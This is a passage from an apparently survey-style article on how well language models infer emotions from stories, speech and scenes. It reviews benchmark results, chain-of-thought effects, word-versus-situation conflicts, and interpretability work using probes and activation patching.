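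The prisoner's dilemma labels raise similar problems. Yeo and Jaidka's table assigns regret only to players who kept the promise. But observers in Houlihan and colleagues' study expected more regret when both players had stolen than after a one-sided betrayal. In other cases they expected envy, contempt and guilt, which were not among the six options.

It is unclear how far Gandhi and colleagues' 41% applies to the prisoner's dilemma. The figure comes from one of their two sets of stories, and the labels for broken promises could fit people's intuitions better or worse. Yeo and Jaidka describe their labels as a theoretically informed baseline, not as universal truths. Collecting enough people's answers to the 432 questions would remove the uncertainty.

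Theory-derived labels also have advantages. They are explicit and easy to produce, and they let researchers vary one appraisal at a time and predict what should change. Psychologists have used them to test people too. *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement* describes the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, in which Ira Roseman's theory of 17 emotions determines which answers are right. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test uses a different appraisal model whose dimensions only partly overlap with Roseman's, so a test-taker's score may depend on which theory the test's creators preferred.

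A further complication with language models is that they may have learned appraisal theory. Yongsatianchot and colleagues found that GPT-4 could summarise the theory and mark which of its factors appeared in a story the model had written. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* compared six models with human test-takers on five published tests, including the Situational Test. A model could score highly on that test by reasoning about a character or by drawing on psychologists' ideas about which appraisals produce which emotion.

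Human-majority labels have weaknesses of their own. The majority can be wrong, as when most viewers of the silent *Golden Balls* clips guessed the outcome incorrectly. A single label also leaves out the answers of the third or so of people who would have chosen something else. Gandhi and colleagues addressed this by having each model answer 20 times and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of people's. The models matched people better than a baseline in which every answer was equally common. Sun and colleagues, who studied how readers appraise real events, found that four open models were close to random at identifying the appraisals on which readers disagree most.

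### Richer scenes and newer models

Both main studies use tidy stories that state the facts explicitly. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmoScene, a set of 4,731 longer scenes that average 82 words. GPT-4o wrote them from a database of emotional events. Three English instructors then judged whether the main character felt each of eight emotions, and the majority answer became the label. About 61% of the scenes have more than one emotion.

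Seven open models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 70B, had macro F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.51 when they answered directly. The scenes have an average of 1.77 emotions out of eight, so answering "yes" to every question would score at most 0.36. Always answering "no" would get about 78% of the individual yes-or-no judgements right. The models got between 76% and 84% right, and three of the seven did no better than always answering "no".

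Kotaprolu and colleagues tried to improve the scores by adjusting each model's answers for how common each emotion is in the dataset and which emotions tend to occur together. This raised the average F1 only from 0.473 to 0.483. Since they estimated the frequencies from the full set of labels, even that gain may be overstated.

The low scores are not clear evidence that models fail to reason about goals, because the scenes are full of bodily signs, such as clammy palms and tense muscles, that a model can often rely on instead. These signs can also mislead. In one scene, Sonia's stomach is unsettled and her muscles are tense as she looks at a friend's holiday photos and compares her routine life with his. The labels are anticipation and sadness, but a model added anger.

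The labels are also uncertain. The instructors agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43), and least of all on trust (0.27), which was both the most common emotion and the one that models missed most often. In one scene, Keisha comforts a stranger's crying baby and offers to hold it, and her emotion is labeled as trust. Gemma 2 9B described her as caring and helpful but found no direct sign of trust. The researchers treat this as evidence that models need the word itself. But many readers might say that the mother, rather than Keisha, shows trust by handing over her baby. The labels are based on Plutchik's theory of emotions, in which "trust" has a broader meaning than it does for most people.

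*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* pairs pleased people with upset ones, which makes its labels clearer, and it uses newer models. In one of its 1,000 scenes, Maya gets an early acceptance email, and Jordan, who thought they were applying together, confronts her. Maya is excited and Jordan is angry. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes under rules that banned about 70 emotional words and phrases, including stock expressions such as smiles and frowns.

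The published figures for each emotion imply that GPT-5.5 chose correctly for about 60% of the pleased people and 77% of the upset ones, compared with 20% for guessing. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators agreed on 84% and 89%, respectively. Their agreement is a fairer comparison than their F1 of 0.930, and GPT-5.5 is still well below it on pleasant emotions.

GPT-5.5 again had trouble with relief. It recognized 96% of the relieved people, but only 42% of the people it labelled relieved really were. It recognized just 20% of the joyful people, and it labelled most of the people whose joy or gratitude it missed as relieved. It was poor at distinguishing an avoided threat from a fulfilled wish or a received favour, which takes more than comparing the goal with the outcome, as most of Amy's story requires.

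With real events, however, the results depended on whether the emotion was pleasant. For unpleasant emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (F1 of 0.64) and GPT-5.2 (0.63) matched what Sun and colleagues' narrators reported feeling better than outside readers did (0.56). For pleasant emotions, the readers (0.62) did better than GPT-5.2 (0.56) and Claude (0.49). The models were most likely to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration.

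Conversations are harder to score, but they show how a model can misjudge a goal. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collects the thoughts of people who were talking to AI systems, and describes four cases in which strong models misread those thoughts. GPT-5.4 took a user's clarification about having no microwave as dissatisfaction, although the user was pleased with the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a user's frustration with an overlong reply as approval. The researchers conclude that the models relied on nearby wording instead of what the user wanted. They picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen.

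No published test of this kind appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), so the results above can't show how well these models infer emotions from goals and outcomes.

### Are models' ideas of emotions too uniform?

A model may do well on typical stories because it has a fixed idea of each emotion. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, since updated with newer models) tested for this by reversing the usual task, naming the emotion and asking about the appraisals. For example, it asked the reader to imagine a recent event in which they had felt guilty, then rate it on 17 questions, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The test has 270 events covering 15 emotions. Eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated all of them, and 72 Americans rated 30 each.

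The broad pattern was similar in models and people, but the models separated the emotions much more sharply. Their ratings of different guilty events were more alike than people's, and their ratings of guilt and sadness were further apart. A simple classifier trained to identify the emotion from the ratings alone had a macro F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 on the models' ratings and 0.26 on people's. Different models also agreed with each other more than different groups of people did.

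Some of this gap could come from noise in the human data, because people rate the same event differently and each event had fewer than four raters on average. The researchers report that their findings hold after controlling for this noise. Naming the emotion may also have encouraged the models to describe a textbook case. When the researchers left the name out, the models' ratings became less sharply divided, but still more so than people's. Without the name, the models also identified an emotion other than the intended one 47% of the time on average, which suggests that many events fit more than one emotion.

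If models do have such uniform ideas, this could help explain why they match a human majority more often than the average person does, since the majority's answer tends to be the typical one. It would also make them less accurate about unusual characters, such as someone who feels guilty about a success. It may partly explain why Gemma linked unfairness with anger regardless of the outcome in Yeo and Jaidka's study.

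### Does it help a model to reason step by step?

The terms System 1 and System 2 suggest that a model would do better if it reasoned for longer. A standard transformer uses the same layers for easy and hard questions, so its closest equivalent to slow thinking is writing out intermediate steps before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to do this, and reasoning models such as o3-mini are trained to do it without the instruction.

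Gandhi and colleagues found the clearest benefit from writing out steps, which raised agreement with the human majority by 6.9 percentage points across all their tasks. The largest gains they describe were for inferring a character's goal, where GPT-4 went from 71% to 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 80%. Steps probably help here because the story contains every fact the model needs, and the model only has to combine them.

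Two newer studies suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *PerSo* (2026) tested three variants of the open model Qwen 3.5 on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Thinking mode improved the two larger variants' answers about emotions but lowered all three variants' scores on what a speaker intended. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) tested models on video clips of people whose feelings differed from what they showed. Telling GPT-5 to work through four appraisals first barely helped it identify the real feeling, but giving it appraisals from a separate analysis raised its accuracy from 50% to 60%.

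The table brings these results together with those from studies already described:

| Study | Models | Material | Effect of writing out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Short stories with stated goals | Agreement with people up 6.9 points |
| Shu and colleagues | 14 models, up to GPT-4o | Reddit posts with a masked emotion word | No gain for GPT-4o, and most others got worse |
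| Kotaprolu and colleagues | Seven open models | Scenes with several emotions | Average F1 down from 0.473 to 0.461 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accounts of real events | F1 for unpleasant emotions down by 0.10 and 0.06 |
| *PerSo* | Qwen 3.5 (35B and 397B) | Persuasive conversations | Accuracy on emotions up 5.5 and 7.8 points |
| *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* | GPT-5, Qwen3-VL | Video clips | Little change for GPT-5, up 7 points for Qwen3-VL |

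Some of the losses have causes unrelated to emotion. In the Reddit test, the three Gemma 2 models often failed to use the required answer format when they wrote out their reasoning steps, so their share of usable answers fell from 99.9% to 76%.

Sun and colleagues found losses when they had each model write an account of how the person had appraised the event, then gave it that account along with the story. The models tended to describe the appraisals in exaggerated emotional language, which the researchers suggest may have misled the later predictions. A model may add emotion words that the story left out and then rely on them. When given the person's own account instead, the models predicted the person's appraisal ratings better, but their choice of emotions improved less consistently.

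More deliberation can also hurt models that already reason at length. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory-of-mind tasks, which require working out what other people believe or want. The scores of o3 and o4-mini fell when the models used more reasoning effort and rose when the length of their reasoning was limited. Writing out steps did help models that were not trained to reason this way. The tasks were not specifically about emotions, but they require similar inference, so the results weaken the idea that models' mistakes about feelings come mainly from answering too quickly.

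## Which does a model follow when words and situation disagree?

If a text says that Tom lied about Ines and that she is furious, word matching, situation association and appraisal-based inference all predict the answer "anger". Researchers can tell these explanations apart only with texts on which the predictions differ, such as texts whose words and situation disagree.

The table shows five kinds of disagreement, with invented examples and the answer each explanation predicts.

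| Kind | Example | Word matching | Situation association | Appraisal-based inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | After Tom lied about her, Ines said she was thrilled to have such a loyal friend. | Joy | Anger | Anger |
| Negated emotion word | Ines was not afraid of the dog, which she had raised from a puppy. | Fear | Affection | Affection |
| Hidden feeling | Ines told her rival how happy she was that he had got the promotion she wanted. | Joy | Disappointment | Disappointment |
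| Mixed feelings | Ines was happy to get the job in Lisbon, though it meant leaving her sick father. | Joy | Joy or sadness | Joy and sadness |
| Unusual reaction that the story explains | Ines lost her job a week after deciding to quit, and the payoff will cover a year of classes. | No answer | Sadness or fear | Relief |

A model that correctly interprets Ines's sarcasm has done more than match the word "thrilled", but it may still have relied on the usual reaction to a betrayal. Only the lost-job case clearly separates situation association from appraisal-based inference, because Ines's plans reverse the usual reaction to losing a job.

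Negation is partly a matter of grammar, so a model that handles "not" correctly will rule out fear in the sentence about the dog without inferring anything about Ines. But "not happy" could mean anything from boredom to rage, and a reader needs the situation to tell which emotion is meant.

Sarcasm and hidden feelings both involve words that differ from the feeling, but a sarcastic speaker usually wants the listener to notice. Someone who hides a feeling does not, so the text may offer few signs of it. Ines may really have been happy for her rival, so "joy" is a reasonable guess. This makes hidden feelings harder to score than sarcasm.

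### EmoBench and the typical reaction

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBench*, objected that older emotion datasets reward common patterns, such as linking loss with sadness. In their example, losing a T-shirt is devastating if it was a gift from a family member who has died, but hardly matters if the owner meant to throw it out. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions by hand, in English and Chinese. Half ask for the best response to an emotional problem. The other half ask what someone feels and why, and several types of these questions set the usual reaction against the facts of the story:

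- **Unexpected outcome:** After a day of bad luck, Jamie drops an ice cream and laughs hysterically. The correct answer is frustration, although laughter usually suggests amusement.
- **Mixed emotions:** Annie wins a competition that her friend Mark also entered. Mark is happy for her, proud of her and disappointed for himself.
- **Strange story:** A teacher gives an F to the best work because F stands for "full". A student who gets an F feels pride.

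EmoBench has no category for hidden feelings. The closest example is Jamie's laughter, which doesn't match what Jamie feels, but Jamie isn't trying to hide anything.

A model had to choose both the right emotion and the right cause to get credit. Random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time, and always choosing the most common option 11.5%. These are the scores in English for OpenAI's two models at the time:

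| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex emotions (mixtures, changes, unexpected outcomes) | 72.5% | 41.8% |
| Emotional cues (such as a sigh or a red face) | 70.5% | 44.6% |
| Personal beliefs and experiences | 54.5% | 33.5% |
| Perspective-taking (false beliefs, tactless remarks, strange stories) | 50.4% | 21.6% |
| All questions | 59.8% | 33.1% |

Mixed feelings and unexpected outcomes gave GPT-4 less trouble than questions about who knows what. One typical error was to answer "disappointment" for the student who got an F, as a model would if it relied on the emotion usually associated with that situation. Another was to link the right emotion to an event but attribute it to someone who didn't know the event had happened. For example, Susan cries because she has finally received a job offer, and her mother walks in and runs to hug her. Models answered that the mother was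 delighted about the offer, although she hadn't heard about it yet.

People did better than the models on samples of 30 questions, although GPT-4 came close to their average. But Sabour and colleagues accepted only volunteers who had answered all six trial questions correctly, so these people were probably better at the test than most.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the newest published EmoBench scores appear to be for much smaller models. In *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026) generated more than 3,000 questions from simulated therapy conversations and fine-tuned several models with about seven billion weights on them. Mistral 7B's score on emotional understanding rose from 10.5, about what it would get by always choosing the most common option, to 20.5, about a third of GPT-4's 2024 score. Some of the gain may come from practice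 with the question format, since the training questions imitate EmoBench's. There seem to be no published EmoBench scores for the strongest models of 2026, so we can't tell from EmoBench whether they would still misread the F.

### Two newer tests of hidden feelings

Two benchmarks from 2026 gave very different results for detecting hidden feelings. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.1 answered 96% of hidden-emotion questions correctly. Its predecessor, GPT-5, did far worse, especially in English, on FACET, a Chinese-English test introduced in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*.

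Much of the difference comes from how the two tests were built. CogToM adapts 46 tasks that psychologists use to study how people understand other minds. In the hidden-emotion task, the model reads about someone who conceals a feeling, then answers questions about what the feeling is and why the person hid it. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Even Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 71%, which suggests the questions are fairly easy.

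CogToM's questions also favour GPT-5.1, which Tong and colleagues used to write most of them, along with proposed answers. The team revised or discarded questions when human annotators disagreed with the proposed answer, so people and GPT-5.1 tend to agree on those that remain. Before these changes, two annotators chose the same answer for only 86% of the hidden-emotion questions.

FACET is much stricter. The model chooses from 62 emotions and must match the experts' answer exactly, and a third of the hidden-emotion items have more than one correct emotion. In one item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He denies it, and she replies, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" The only emotional word is "happily", but the correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

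FACET also has a task in which the model predicts a feeling from the situation without any open expression of it. In one item, an 18-year-old walks in as her brother's classmates are laughing at a video of her, aged ten, performing in a bedsheet. Because this task uses the same 62 emotions and the same scoring, it allows a rough comparison between emotional words that are missing and words that mislead:

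| Model and language | Openly expressed feeling | Situation only | Feeling hidden behind words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 60.3% | 55.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 59.7% | 50.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 57.2% | 51.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5, Chinese | 66.9% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese | 67.3% | 49.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Chinese | 67.0% | 56.7% | 48.2% |

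In English, all nine models tested did worse on hidden feelings than on situations alone, as we would expect if misleading words do more harm than missing ones. But in Chinese, four of the nine, including GPT-5 and Gemini, did better on hidden feelings. If misleading words were the main obstacle, we would expect the same pattern in Chinese as in English.

Translation may be part of the reason. Mary's reply sounds odd in English, and a reader could easily miss the anger in it. The tasks also use different stories, and the hidden-feeling task has more items with several correct emotions (20 of 60, against 13). The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the models followed the words.

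CogToM also has tasks on unusual reactions and contradictory feelings, but they don't test whether a model can infer the emotion in these other kinds of conflict, because they describe the person's emotion and ask for its cause. A model that would have predicted the usual reaction can still answer correctly, so a correct answer shows only that it can explain the unusual one afterwards. The same applies to part of *ToMBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark with many of the same categories. It defines its ability for unusual reactions as "inferring or explaining" them, two tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

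CogToM's sarcasm questions were not subtle. Its two annotators agreed on 99% of them, and most models scored between 80% and 95% on the group of tasks that includes sarcasm, lies and jokes.

### Spoken words against tone of voice

Speech allows a cleaner conflict than text because an actor can say the same sentence in an angry voice and a happy one. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used this to build LISTEN, a set of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about short recordings. Chen and colleagues presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. It has four conditions:

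- **Neutral words:** Actors say sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" in different emotional tones. The tone determines the correct answer.
- **Matching:** Words and tone express the same emotion, as when a frustrated speaker asks, "What the hell is this?"
- **Conflicting:** Sarcastic lines from television shows pair positive words with a negative tone, or the reverse.
- **No words:** The recording contains only sounds such as laughter or sighs.

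In the first three conditions, a model received the transcript, the recording or both. When it received only the transcript, the correct answer was the emotion of the words, which was always "neutral" in the first condition.

The researchers describe six audio models, but one of them, Qwen3-Instruct, accepts only text. It scored 66.6% on neutral transcripts, 33.5% on matching ones and 38.0% on conflicting ones. The table gives the accuracy of the other five, all from 2025, and of a program that always gives the most common answer:

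| Condition and input | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni 30B | Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, transcript | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Neutral words, recording | 34.0% | 29.3% | 16.5% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| Neutral words, both | 19.8% | 25.3% | 15.2% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Matching, transcript | 36.4% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 26.5% |
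| Matching, recording | 36.6% | 42.4% | 36.0% | 30.7% | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Matching, both | 38.6% | 43.1% | 36.0% | 38.9% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting, transcript | 34.0% | 34.6% | 31.0% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 39.0% |
| Conflicting, recording | 38.5% | 37.4% | 36.0% | 35.8% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Conflicting, both | 39.1% | 39.1% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| No words, recording | 22.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 32.6% |

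A model can score well by luck if it often gives an answer that is often correct. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated a second baseline, the accuracy a model would get if it kept its habits but ignored the input:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of questions for which i is correct. With neutral transcripts, "neutral" is always correct, so the baseline is how often the model answers "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline is 96.6%, the same as its score. The high scores in the first row therefore show that the models label neutral sentences as neutral, but they don't measure whether the models can tell emotions apart.

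The neutral sentences also give the best evidence that words can outweigh tone. Given only the angry recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "anger" 38% of the time and "neutral" 48% of the time. With the transcript added, "anger" fell to 11% and "neutral" rose to 76%. The recordings already contained the same words, so presenting them as text must have given them more influence on the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in the opposite direction, answering "anger" for 40% of the angry recordings without the transcript and 54% with it. Its overall score on neutral sentences also rose, from 34.9% to 41.7%.

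Chen and colleagues conclude that the models "transcribe" more than they "listen". But Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered "neutral" for most laughs and sighs, which contain no words to mislead it. Such a model may answer "neutral" whenever it finds no clear sign of emotion, which would produce many of the same errors on neutral sentences.

The conflicting condition fits the researchers' conclusion even less well. When the models received the recording, many of their answers were "ridicule" or "frustration", which a literal reading of cheerful words would be unlikely to produce. They seem to have noticed the sarcasm without identifying the emotion behind it, such as anger or disgust. But few of their scores beat the 39.0% they would have got by always giving the most common answer, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both inputs, did so clearly. The condition also has only 381 questions across the three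 kinds of input.

A later speech benchmark also points to weak use of tone. *EmoS* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro often overrated spoken replies that made sense but had the wrong tone.

### What speech results imply for text

LISTEN does not show that a text-only model follows emotion words over the situation, because it sets words against tone of voice, which a written story lacks. In a story, one part of the text conflicts with another, and a model reads both through the same input. Builders of speech models often start from a text model and train it further on audio, so these models may use tone poorly because they learned to use it last. A text model has no such reason to neglect a sentence about what happened to someone.

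The transcript-only scores don't fill this gap, because LISTEN rewards a literal reading of the transcript. One line begins, "You're right, the party's fantastic. Please, tell me more." The speaker then complains sarcastically of having heard about the party all week. Many readers would recognise the sarcasm without hearing the voice, but the correct answer for the transcript is "excitement". A text model that inferred the speaker's irritation would be marked wrong.

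LISTEN suggests a hypothesis worth testing on text, that a model may answer "neutral" when the wording is flat even if the events are emotional. LISTEN's own neutral sentences can't test this because they describe nothing emotional. A test would need scenes like Keeman's, which describe terrible events in plain language.

The clearest test of how much a model relies on an emotion word would be to insert one that contradicts a story and compare the model's answers before and after. Few published experiments do this with text. Sosea and Caragea's misleading texts come closest, but the students who wrote them also changed other wording, and the models tested were old. In Yeo and Jaidka's stories, the words can conflict with the situation, as when a character calls an outcome unfair after profiting from it, but "unfair" is an appraisal word rather than an emotion word.

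Research on negation mostly concerns language in general. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) links better understanding of negation to affixes, such as the "un" in "unhappy", but it is not a test of emotion. *Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025) tested sarcasm in nine models that accept images, using EmoBench-Reddit, a benchmark separate from EmoBench. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o generally did best, while two small models did far worse on the harder sarcasm questions, scoring as low as 0.31 on one type of question. This is consistent with larger models being less easily misled by literal wording, but the smaller ones may also have had trouble with the images or the questions themselves.

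## Where inside a model does an emotion judgement form?

Even when the words and the situation suggest different emotions, a model could have reached the correct answer in more than one way, so some researchers examine the intermediate numbers it computes. They can also change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public, so most of the evidence comes from small open models from 2024 and 2025.

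### How information moves through the layers

Researchers call the list of numbers that a transformer computes for a token at a given layer the token's hidden state, and they call the running total that passes from layer to layer the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention adds information gathered from the token itself and the tokens before it. A feed-forward network, which handles each token separately, then adds the result of a further computation. For one token at layer l:

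h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the hidden state, a is the attention output and m is the feed-forward output. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can reach the final layer.

A language model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token. Suppose a prompt contains the text "My dog died last week" and ends with "Answer:". The last token is the colon, which starts out with no information about the dog. The model can answer "sadness" from the text only if attention in some layer carries information from the earlier words to the colon. Much of the research on where a judgement forms is a search for the layers where this happens.

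### What a probe can and can't show

The usual tool for this search is a linear probe, which computes a score for each emotion from the activations at one place in the model:

ŷ = Wᵀx + b

The activations x are a list of numbers (2,048 in the small model Llama 3.2 1B). W contains one weight for each combination of activation and emotion, b contains one constant per emotion, and ŷ contains the scores. To score a text for anger, the probe multiplies each activation by its anger weight, sums the results and adds the anger constant. It predicts the emotion with the highest score. Researchers train a separate probe at each layer on some of the texts and test it on the rest, without changing the model.

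When a probe separates two groups, such as angry and neutral texts, many studies report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen angry text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. For example, a probe might give three angry texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three neutral texts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The angry text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

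AUROC has the advantage of not requiring a cutoff. If we call every text that scores above 0.5 angry, the probe is right about four of the six texts, but with a cutoff of 0.35 it is right about five.

A classifier's high score shows that the activations contain information about the emotion, but not that the model uses it. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B separated pairs of emotions with an accuracy above 0.9 at every layer, but the model itself labelled only about 19% of texts correctly. The figures aren't directly comparable, because separating two emotions is easier than choosing from a whole list, but the gap is large.

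A probe may also score well because of the words in the texts. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to distinguish ten emotions in people's descriptions of events. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, against 10% for guessing. But a classifier given only which words each text contained, weighted by how distinctive they were, reached 54.6%, so the model's activations added only nine points to what word counts provided. One text labelled "furious" contains "pissed", for instance. Others, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", have no emotion word, though a word like "broke" may still help a classifier.

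Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect a speaker's emotion even when the dialogue did not express it. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was right 76% of the time on held-out dialogues in which speakers hid their feelings. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

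### What activation patching adds

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information at a particular place by changing the activations there. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another text. For example, researchers could copy activations between the model's runs on two descriptions of real events from the crowd-enVENT corpus, "A housemate came at me with a knife" (fear) and "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride).

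1. Run the model on the knife text and save its activations.
2. Run it on the cobbler text, but at one chosen place replace the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

If the answer changes from pride to fear, the copied activations were enough to change the judgement. A related experiment, called ablation or knockout, sets activations to zero to test whether the model needs them.

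Patching gives causal evidence that a probe can't, but it doesn't show what the copied activations represent. The activations from the knife text might encode the word "knife", the usual reaction to an attack, or the writer's belief that someone is about to hurt them. Copying any of these could produce the answer "fear".

### The middle layers of ten models

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to ten models from five families (Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral), with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained two example texts with their emotions, followed by a crowd-enVENT description, and the model had to choose one of 13 labels. The models matched the writer's own label about 40% of the time or somewhat more, compared with about 50% for human readers and about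 7% for guessing.

The researchers analysed only the texts on which a model agreed with the writer, at least 2,700 for each model. This suits a study of how a model reaches a correct answer, but it probably favours texts with telling words or familiar events, which a small model is most likely to get right. The researchers also don't describe removing emotion words from the texts. Keeman has since repeated this kind of analysis with scenes that contain no emotion words.

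The accuracy of linear probes rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle in all ten models. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it stopped improving after layer 10. A probe with one hidden layer did considerably better in the early layers but levelled off at the same point. The early layers therefore contain emotional information that a linear probe misses.

Patching pointed to the same region. Copying whole hidden states had no effect in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and usually transferred the emotion from layer 10 onwards. Success in the late layers is unsurprising, since the hidden state by then contains nearly everything that determines the answer. Copying attention outputs was more informative because it worked only around layers 9 to 11. Copying feed-forward outputs worked in a similar but slightly later range. Setting attention outputs to zero did the most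 damage at layer 10, and removing attention in later layers made little difference. Tak and colleagues conclude that attention in a few middle layers gathers emotional information from the text and brings it to the last token, where the feed-forward networks process it.

Layer 10 is only an approximate location. The comparison of all ten models patched windows of five neighbouring layers at once, because smaller changes had too little effect on the larger models. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching a single layer worked less often than patching three or five.

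They also checked whether the middle layers matter for any question in this format. When they asked for the first word of each text instead of its emotion, the final layers mattered most, so the prompt's format alone does not explain the result. But finding the first word requires no understanding of the text, so a better comparison would be another question about meaning, such as where the event took place. If the middle layers mattered for that question too, they would be where the model interprets text in general, rather than where it processes emotion in particular.

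### How firm is the location?

Other studies agree that emotional information is usually easiest to read somewhere in the middle, but they disagree about where:

| Model | Study | Layer with the best probe | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tak and colleagues | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bollepally and colleagues | 11 of 28 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) | 14 of 28 | 50% |
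| Qwen3-4B | *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* | 27 of 36 | 75% |

The two results for Llama 3.2 3B are compatible, because Bollepally and colleagues found similar accuracy from layer 8 to layer 17, a range so wide that it is hard to call it a location. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, describe emotional information as spread across layers, with a structure that stays stable at different depths. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, describe the layer effects in Tak and colleagues' work as unstable and suggest that emotions may arise from processes distributed over many layers. Their experiments concern how models write emotional text, which may work differently from judging someone else's feelings.

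These positions conflict less than they seem to, because information can be present in many layers even if attention moves most of it to the last token in only a few.

### Do these layers respond to words or to the situation?

Tak and colleagues recorded which tokens the last token attended to most in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. In early layers, these were mostly tokens that mark the structure of the prompt. From layer 9, they included emotionally important words in the text.

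Word matching predicts this, but so do the other explanations. A model has to use the word "died" to infer that someone's dog has died, whether it then links the word directly to sadness, recalls how people react to a pet's death or considers what the dog meant to its owner. In addition, attention measures how much weight a token gets, which is not the same as its effect on the answer.

Bollepally and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B as it wrote replies to people. Emotion-related tokens got 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the person's message. But the whole message got only 5.8% of the model's attention, since most went to the instructions, the formatting and a marker that opens the text. The researchers identified the emotion-related tokens by their activations, not from a word list, so these tokens may not all be emotion words.

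Better evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who changed one detail of a prompt and followed the effect through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the space of activations, and they could measure how strongly any new text activates it. Four comparisons are relevant here:

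- **Negation:** "Feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it activated the emotion's vector about equally in early layers, measured at the emotion word. By the late layers, the activation for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero.
- **Earlier context:** A user writes that a marriage has been going either "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Over the description of the party, early layers barely differed between the versions, but late layers did.
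- **Dose:** A user feels great after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. Early layers showed no clear difference. In late layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active for the higher dose.
- **Two people:** A text says that one person feels one emotion and another person feels a different one. When a later word such as "her" referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers.

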